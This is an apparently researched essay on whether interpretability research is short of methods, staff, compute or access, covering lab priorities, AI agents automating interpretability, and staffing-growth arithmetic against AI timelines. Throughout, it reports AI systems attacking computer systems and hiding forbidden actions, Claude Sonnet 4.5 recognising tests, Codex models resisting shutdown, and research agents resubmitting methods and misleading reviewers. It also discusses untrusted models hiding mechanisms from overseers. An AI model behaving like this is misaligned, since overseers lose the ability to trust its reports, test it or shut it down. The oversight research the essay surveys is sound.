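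Critics of the new approach think it could worsen the shortage of methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research needs resources that black-box testing doesn't, so if people judge both only by results on a task, the work that produces understanding may not survive. A commenter on the December post similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Smith and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but say their own team disagrees about how many. They expect the field to have too many such researchers rather than too few, because most people who join it enjoy that kind of work.

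### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described its own change of focus a year later, on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. It now spends much more of its time on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't mention in their written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

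Lindsey's reasons are more about urgent needs than failed methods. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so the company needs other ways to monitor them. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this, and the team has worked on several such cases, including one that arose while AISI was testing a Claude model's hacking abilities.

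That sounds like a shortage of staff. Someone who spends a month investigating an incident can't spend that month on basic research, and Anthropic has only about 50 interpretability researchers by the estimate used earlier.

Other details suggest that the team also changed its mind about methods. Lindsey says the shift happened over the past year, so it had probably begun before most of the incidents. By May 2026, Anthropic's web page about the team already described a move from mapping mechanisms to studying real models. In its remaining basic research, the team now describes models at several levels of detail instead of always starting from the smallest components. A team that was only short of time would have had less reason to change how it does basic research.

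The shift probably reflects both causes, though Anthropic has some control over the shortage of staff because it could pay for a much larger interpretability team. It moved staff to safety projects in late 2026, but *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that they went to security, compliance and safeguards. But experienced interpretability researchers are harder to get than funding, and a company can't train them during an incident.

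The two teams influence each other, so their views are not independent evidence against full reverse-engineering. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's December 2025 post, and the post uses his team's work as its main example.

### What extra resources have bought

That example is also the best evidence for the value of internal access. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The result couldn't be trusted because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team calculated a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

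The team had five people, and the vector came from a single pair of prompts. A university could have afforded the computing many times over, but no outside group had the necessary access to Claude. The 8% may be too high if the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely. The book direction had similar effects in GLM-5, which is a reason to take the possibility more seriously.

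Smith and colleagues attribute much of the five-person team's success to its access to models. Its members were among the first to examine the internals of new frontier models, and they could read records of what the models did during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind has the same advantage with Gemini but not with its competitors' models. When other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted shutdown after clear instructions, Google DeepMind's team couldn't investigate properly because the models were closed.

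It is harder to find a result that required a large staff. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) comes closest, with 27 authors, all at Anthropic, who had to build the tools for tracing circuits as well as use them on a commercial model. Once the method existed, Hanna and Ameisen could trace planning circuits in five Qwen models by themselves, though they also drew on the larger team's experience, since Ameisen had been a core contributor to the Anthropic paper. This suggests that a large team helps most when a new tool needs a lot of engineering, and much less once other people can use it.

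Small projects have also improved methods. A two-author fellowship project by Ayonrinde and Lindsey produced the latest version of the Jacobian lens, which found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the two earlier versions. Anyone using the original can swap in the new version.

Extra computing power has brought smaller gains. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones miss. But adding computing power reduces the error only slowly, as it did in ByteDance's transcoders, and a lower error doesn't guarantee better features.

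If it holds up, Nick Cammarata's work on neurons would be the clearest sign that the field was short of ideas. He now estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He began to change his mind about an older image model when he looked again at a neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars. He had seen the same grid of pictures hundreds of times, but when he asked what they had in common, he saw within seconds that the neuron detected a V shape.

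More money would not have produced that observation, though checking it across large models took many months and modern AI tools. The estimates for Qwen are preliminary. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), thezvi calls the work an important update but thinks some of the excitement was excessive. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, while specialists were calmer.

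### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, answered Google DeepMind's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving his own opinion rather than his team's. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, which can take many attempts and easily mislead the programmer. A debugger shows what the program is doing at each step and often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

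He also expects very powerful AI to look quite different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. Understanding why it works gives them a better chance of predicting the failure.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those that its written explanation predicts, or switch off everything outside a proposed circuit, and then check whether the model still performs well. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which means the methods are far from full understanding but have plenty of room for measurable improvement.

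Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team's circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model, while Gao's team trained its models to be simple, which would be too expensive to do for a frontier model. He hopes to produce an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and to use what he learns from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

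A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argued that being certain of any answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, and that a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

Another commenter gave what seems to me a better reason to keep some people on ambitious work. A model trained against what an interpretability tool finds may learn to evade the tool, whereas deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem. The commenter considered an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, weak results so far don't show that more resources would be wasted.

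*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both camps are missing something and proposes training interpretability tools directly, in a way that can scale. If such tools kept improving with more data and computing power, the field would lack resources rather than methods, and money could fix that.

### Which resource is scarcest?

Cheap methods already produce **useful clues in an investigation**, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows. Outside the companies, the scarcest resource for this work is access to closed models. Inside the companies, it is the time of experienced researchers, since each incident can occupy several of them. More funding for university computers would do little to relieve either shortage.

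For **reliable detection of most problems**, the field most needs realistic test cases with known answers. Google DeepMind's comparison was possible because the researchers knew which prompts were harmful. Nobody has similar labels for deception in frontier models. Planted flaws help, but they can be too easy to find. In one exercise that Marks worked on, searching the training data by meaning worked well for uncovering a model's hidden goal, partly because some documents were obviously suspicious. The companies' records of training and real incidents are the best raw material for harder tests, so the shortage of proven methods is partly due to a lack of access.

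A lack of methods is clearly the main obstacle to **near-complete understanding**. If every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, running them on more chips is unlikely to help much. More people could still help if they tried different ideas instead of joining the most popular one, as many did with SAEs. Computing power would become the main constraint only after someone found a method that worked on a small model. The amount of computing power that weight-sparse training needs suggests that this constraint could then be severe.

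## Can AI systems supply the missing research labour?

AI agents (language models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own) can already do a lot of the interpretability work whose results a computer can check. They label features and search for circuits much faster than people do. They are less reliable at explaining what a circuit does, which takes up much of an experienced researcher's time. They also speed up capabilities research, where results are usually easier to score, so automation could widen the gap between interpretability and capabilities.

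### From labels to whole experiments

Interpreting models by hand is slow even in easy cases. Gao and colleagues fully explained circuits for only three of their 20 tasks, and each took a researcher about a day. They chose those three because they looked simple, and they had also trained the models to be simple.

Labelling neurons was one of the first steps that researchers automated. In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict from it how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues checked the most confident explanations and found that even these had high error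 rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts they supposedly stood for.

Programs can also find circuits. *MechRL* (2026) divides this work into three steps. A researcher first chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it, and then decides which parts of the model to treat as units. The third step is to remove connections, checking after each removal that the behaviour remains, until only a small circuit is left. A program does this search because there can be tens of thousands of connections. *MechRL* trains an agent to do it, but automates only the search, "not the interpretation of what each component computes".

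Newer agents make more of the research decisions. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) chooses which features to study and keeps revising its explanations of them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes others that choose among probes, SAEs and circuit-finding tools to answer a question about a model.

The same survey reports that current interpretability tools give these agents no clear advantage. Its example is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder is a partial exception, since it sometimes helped agents find the cause of a planted fault. Agents can often investigate a model just by talking to it, so a successful audit doesn't show that the agent did any interpretability.

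### How an agent explains a circuit

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe one of these systems in detail. One of its tasks is to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The work has five steps:

1. A person chooses the behaviour, supplies 20 example prompts and lists the components of the circuit, in this case 18 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words).
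2. Software measures which earlier words each head reads from, and which next words the model favours at each layer, on ten of the prompts.
3. Claude Opus 4.1 takes one component at a time, reads the results and writes three to five hypotheses about what it does.
4. Claude designs experiments to test the hypotheses, revises them and repeats this until it settles on an answer. It can write new prompts, or replace the component's output with its output on another prompt and see how the model's answer changes.
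5. Claude groups the components that seem to do the same job and describes each group.

In one experiment Claude replaced the two people with a company and a client to test whether the head responded to grammatical roles or only to people giving things to each other. Claude used about 14 tool calls per component on average.

A person still decides which behaviour is worth explaining, which components to look at and which tools the agent gets. Someone also has to judge whether the final explanation is right. Haklay and colleagues tried to automate this judgement by having GPT-5 compare Claude's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts.

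The agent looked competitive with the experts by this measure, though it didn't match them consistently. Claude did about as well when it read a fixed set of results once and designed no experiments, so either the experiments added little or the comparison couldn't detect what they added.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

The comparison with published work had other problems. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their jobs from memory. Its analysis had shown no sign of this, because it didn't mention recognising the task and mostly used different words from the original paper. For at least one other circuit, it could guess an explanation close to the published one.

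The researchers tested whether Claude was using the evidence by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Claude's accuracy fell sharply when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't just reciting the paper. Below that level, its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

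Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Experts had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that, across 150 passages, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would still have been scored as correct.

They therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured the distance between heads *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> as

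distance = ½ (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, here the model's next-token predictions before and after an exchange. KQ means exchanging the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and OV means exchanging those that determine what it copies. The silhouette score measures how close heads are to others in their own group compared with heads in other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher is better.

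| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Claude without experiments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking where objects are | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

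The agent's groups were better than random ones but on average worse than the experts' on all five circuits. Its results varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping of the acronym circuit scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. A researcher with an automatic test like this could run a cheap agent many times and keep the best attempt. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It checks only the grouping, so a correct group could still have a wrong description.

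Claude Opus 4.1 came out in 2025. Newer models may do better, but they may also have memorised more of the papers used to test them. Until recently, there was little else to test agents on. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) presents its benchmark as the first for explaining circuits.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

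The most impressive results in automated safety research come from outside interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. These included deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

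For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. Once another copy of Claude had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

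fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method had to improve the result on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

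The human comparison covered seven of the ten behaviours. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could see a method's score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, the top one is partly luck. A fairer test would let the human researchers run experiments too.

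The study is better evidence that agents are cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding GPU costs, which is less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference in 30 runs.

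The agents used existing interpretability techniques only as tools. None of their tasks was to explain a model or find out why those techniques worked. Activation steering, which Lindsey's team applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, was used in 24% of the agents' 1,601 methods and in 74% of those from the main run on flattery. The agents typically steered a copy of the model away from flattery and then trained the original to imitate it.

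An earlier Anthropic study has the same limitation, because its task also came with a number to improve. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested whether models could speed up alignment research as they already did capabilities research. Nine agents worked on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, compared with 23% for two human researchers, and used 800 hours and about $18,000.

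A numerical score can be misleading if it comes from only one test. When Chen and colleagues let the agents see their score on just one test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two similar tests it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. Agents optimising a single measure of an explanation's faithfulness would probably find similar shortcuts, and interpretability has no agreed set of measures to combine.

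The title of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader than the paper's, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The paper's title fits the evidence better. Most of the failures that interpretability researchers worry about are not yet well characterized.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Capabilities researchers can use the same agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude leads when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the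 measured work fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The two copies could easily share a bias, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage, provided the rating method stayed the same.

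A share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. METR looked into this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

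Anthropic also disclosed that, during one week in July, safety received about 6% of its computing for AI research and development and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. The higher share for AI-driven research may reflect a deliberate choice, or it may be higher simply because large training runs, which are mostly for capabilities, count only toward the first total.

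Neither figure separates interpretability from other safety work, but they are enough to estimate how much computing interpretability would need to match its current staffing relative to capabilities. Anthropic has about 37 people working on capabilities for every one on interpretability. If everything outside safety's 12% of the computing for AI-driven research counts as capabilities, interpretability would need 2.4% of the total to match this ratio (88 ÷ 2.4 is about 37), or a fifth of safety's share.

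Interpretability probably gets less AI labour than capabilities research. Safety's 6% share of roughly $12 billion in yearly research computing is about $700 million, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers use perhaps $10 million to $100 million of computing, or 1% to 14% of the safety share. If agents' computing follows the same pattern, capabilities research gets at least 50 times as much AI labour as interpretability, and automation is currently widening the resource gap between them at Anthropic. This estimate relies on one week's data and a rough guess about interpretability's computing, so a single figure from Anthropic could overturn it.

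### When automation would narrow the gap

Changing that ratio would be cheap. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. One percent of that would be 300 agents, roughly the number of people who work on interpretability worldwide. At $4 an hour each, running them day and night would cost about $10.5 million a year, plus the cost of their experiments.

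Interpretability has one advantage over capabilities research in using AI labour. Many of its experiments only require running a model on some prompts with part of it switched off, so an agent can do thousands of them in the time a capabilities team needs for one large training run, and faster researchers don't shorten that run.

The difficulty is checking what the agents produce. An old rule in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

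speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that agents can take over, and *s* is how many times faster they do that work. Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people (*s* = 10). A capabilities project that is 90% automatable (*p* = 0.9) would run 5.3 times as fast. An interpretability project in which people still spend half of the original time judging explanations (*p* = 0.5) would run only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could at most double its speed. If a better automatic test raised the automatable share to 80%, the project would run 3.6 times as fast.

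These percentages are invented, but The Next Web reports a real bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint now that Claude writes so much of the code. A good automatic test of explanations would therefore help interpretability more than a faster agent would.

Capabilities research already has many such tests, because researchers can check whether a program runs or a maths answer is correct. Chen and colleagues expect this difference to matter more as models improve. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks were ready. Some future failures, however, may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to see one. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

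### Can an untrusted model explain another one?

An agent that explains a model may be untrustworthy, especially if it is a copy of that model or closely related to it. If both have learned to hide something, the agent could leave it out of the explanation. Human researchers would find the omission hard to notice, because they would be relying on the agent for work they didn't have time to do themselves.

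AI agents doing research already sometimes break rules to improve their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. One of these agents planned to disguise a banned kind of training data, writing "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only one of the 39 attempts, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor could read their chains of thought.

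*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, argues that even without sabotage by the agents, automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company that wrongly believes it has found a solution will go ahead with its next model, which it could have held back if it had known the research had failed. The argument concerns tasks such as explaining a model's motives, where people have no reliable way to check the answer.

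If an explanation makes predictions, researchers can test it without trusting its author, even if the author is a dishonest AI agent. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. One part of it detects opening brackets. An attention head averages that signal over all the text so far, and another head uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake. The complete model did start to make this mistake on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

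Interventions give a second check. When Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuits, the models could still do the tasks. When they switched off only the circuits, the models mostly couldn't. Interventions can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, so it is best to combine them with predictions about how the unmodified model behaves.

These checks lose much of their value if the agent chooses its own tests, because it can pick tests that its explanation will pass. Researchers could have the agent commit to an explanation first, as Chen and colleagues did by freezing each agent's short paper before the agent saw any results. A person, or a weaker model they have more reason to trust, could then choose the tests. Shuffling the experimental data, as Haklay and colleagues did, would also help expose an agent that writes the same explanation whatever the evidence.

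Testing predictions works less well for claims that something is absent. If an agent reports that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, the only prediction to test is that the model won't deceive them, and a model that rarely deceives people would pass almost any such test. Researchers can plant hidden mechanisms in other models and count how many the agent finds, but an agent that recognises the exercise could do its best work only then.

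## Could plausible growth in resources close the gap in time?

Hiring alone almost certainly won't turn interpretability into a reliable check on AI models by the end of 2027, when some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. It might do so by the end of 2028 if staff numbers at least double every year and Amodei's most hopeful date is right. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until the 2030s, the field could reach that point in time at or near its present rate of growth. Delaying more capable models by a year would help more than any hiring plan a field of about 300 people could realistically carry out.

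### What growth does to the headcount

McAleese's list had 122 interpretability FTEs in September 2025. If that number grew by 21% a year, the rate he measured for technical safety as a whole, it would reach 122 × 1.21<sup>3</sup> = 216 in 2028. The table also shows the result if staff double every year, and repeats both calculations for the middle and high estimates of the worldwide total in November 2026.

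| Starting count | 2028, at 21% a year | 2030, at 21% a year | 2028, doubling yearly | 2030, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 (the list, 2025) | 216 | 316 | 976 | 3,904 |
| 310 (middle estimate, 2026) | 454 | 665 | 1,240 | 4,960 |
| 750 (high estimate, 2026) | 1,098 | 1,608 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The interpretability field would take almost five years to grow from 310 people to match the 9,300 now working on capabilities at the leading companies, even if it doubled every year and those companies stopped hiring today. But interpretability may not need equal numbers, so it is more useful to calculate how quickly its staff would have to grow to finish a given amount of work by a given date.

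### Five years of work in two

Amodei's 5 to 10 years, counted from April 2025, assumed that interpretability stayed "on its current trajectory". Suppose that trajectory means staff growth of 21% a year, and that progress is proportional to the total number of researcher-years. If *N*<sub>0</sub> people work in the field at the start and their number multiplies by *g* each year, the work they do in *T* years is

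∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *N*<sub>0</sub> *g*<sup>*t*</sup> d*t* = *N*<sub>0</sub> (*g*<sup>*T*</sup> − 1) / ln *g*

The integral adds up the staff at every moment between the start and year *T*. With *g* = 1.21 and *T* = 5, it comes to 8.36 *N*<sub>0</sub>. To do the same work in two years, the field needs a *g* for which

*N*<sub>0</sub> (*g*<sup>2</sup> − 1) / ln *g* = 8.36 *N*<sub>0</sub>

The starting headcount cancels out, leaving *g* ≈ 3.3, so staff would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year, or elevenfold in two years.

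Extra researchers probably add less than that, because some of them will repeat each other's work or wait for the same experiments. A gloomier assumption is that the pace of progress at each moment rises only with the square root of staff, so that doubling the staff makes the work go 41% faster. The integral becomes

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> √(*N*<sub>0</sub> *g*<sup>*t*</sup>) d*t* = 2√*N*<sub>0</sub> (*g*<sup>*T*/2</sup> − 1) / ln *g*

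Five years on trend now give 6.41 √*N*<sub>0</sub>, and two years of growth by a factor of *g* a year give 2√*N*<sub>0</sub> (*g* − 1) / ln *g*. When the two are set equal, the starting headcount cancels again and *g* is about 7.4. Two years of growth at that rate would take the field from 310 people to about 17,000, nearly twice the present capabilities staff of the leading companies.

The headcount cancels, so these growth rates are the same whether the field has 140 people or 750. They do depend on the trend rate, which is less certain for interpretability than for technical safety as a whole. If the trend is really 40% a year, five years at the trend rate contain more work, and the required growth in the proportional case rises from 3.3-fold to about 4.6-fold.

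### When is the deadline?

The AI Futures Project, which regularly revises its published forecasts of AI progress, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

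Their dates have moved a lot in a short time. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value above all their software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts, held with somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

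The main reason for the jump was METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which they had given less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

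In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi accepts the finding but draws a milder conclusion. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring earlier signs.

Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters often extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Naam points to internal data from OpenAI and Google on real work, which is messier. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable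 figures. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

Longer forecasts tend to use other milestones. In February 2026 Amodei gave a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, and thought it might come much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming it happens this century. Respondents answered in April and May, before METR's report.

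These forecasts can't be averaged into one deadline, because AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms professionals in every office job. The automation of AI research is the more relevant milestone for interpretability, because new models could then arrive faster than people can study them.

### How fast would staff have to grow?

By December 2026, 20 months of Amodei's estimated 5 to 10 years had passed. If interpretability had kept to his schedule, 3.3 to 8.3 years of work remained at the trend rate of resource growth. The same integrals give how fast resources would have to grow to finish the work by each deadline.

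| Deadline | 3.3 trend years left, proportional | 3.3 left, square root | 8.3 left, proportional | 8.3 left, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 13-fold a year | 100-fold | 94-fold | 2,600-fold |
| End of 2028 | 2.1-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.2-fold | 20-fold |
| End of 2030 | 21% is enough | 21% is enough | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2047 or later | 21% is enough | 21% is enough | 21% is enough | 21% is enough |

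No field could meet the 2027 deadline by hiring. The field could meet the 2028 deadline only if Amodei's shorter estimate is right. If his longer estimate is right, meeting the 2030 deadline would require staff to double every year, which would take the field from 310 people to almost 5,000.

A lack of money would not rule out the more modest cases. If the field grew 2.1-fold a year for two years, it would have about 1,400 people. At the current average of roughly $700,000 per person, including computing, they would cost about $1 billion a year, or 2% of what the leading companies probably spend on capabilities.

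### What the arithmetic leaves out

New researchers have to learn the field before they can contribute. If they contribute nothing in their first year, nobody hired from now on could help meet the 2027 deadline. Only people hired in the coming year could help meet a deadline at the end of 2028, so the field would need to grow about 6.5-fold in that year instead of 2.1-fold. Experienced researchers would also have to spend time training new ones. In a field that grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the staff have less than a year's experience.

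Some steps also have to happen in sequence. Researchers need a method that works on a small model before they can adapt it to a frontier model, and a company would want to see it succeed on real problems for some months before relying on it. If these steps take two years from now, adding more people would not get them done by the end of 2027.

Interpretability researchers also have to keep up with new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. At that pace, researchers who took nine months to build dictionaries of features for a model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3, would be about six models behind by the time they finished. Amodei's estimate presumably allowed for better models, but he made it before the recent speed-up.

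Headcounts also ignore computing power and access. Without more of both, a thousand new university researchers would mostly study small open-weight models.

Even the square root may be too optimistic about the value of extra labour. METR reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet AI seems to have made progress in capabilities only about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to some power *a*, then

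12<sup>*a*</sup> = 1.7, so *a* = ln 1.7 / ln 12 ≈ 0.21

With returns like that, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 16%. To finish 3.3 trend years of work by the end of 2028, the interpretability field would have to grow about twelvefold a year. But the estimated gain of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high. If the true gain were fourfold, *a* would be about 0.38, closer to the square root. Interpretability may also get more from extra labour than capabilities research does, because it depends less on large training runs.

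The model also assumes that enough extra work will reach the goal. Near-complete understanding may require an idea that researchers don't yet have, and no rate of growth in resources can guarantee that they will have it by a given date.

### Has any field grown this fast?

Organisations with plenty of money sometimes grow quickly. Anthropic grew 2.7-fold a year, though much of that growth was outside research. The number of people working on NASA's programmes, including contractors, rose from under 50,000 in 1960 to roughly 400,000 in 1965, a little over 50% a year. NASA had a national goal and a large share of the federal budget behind it.

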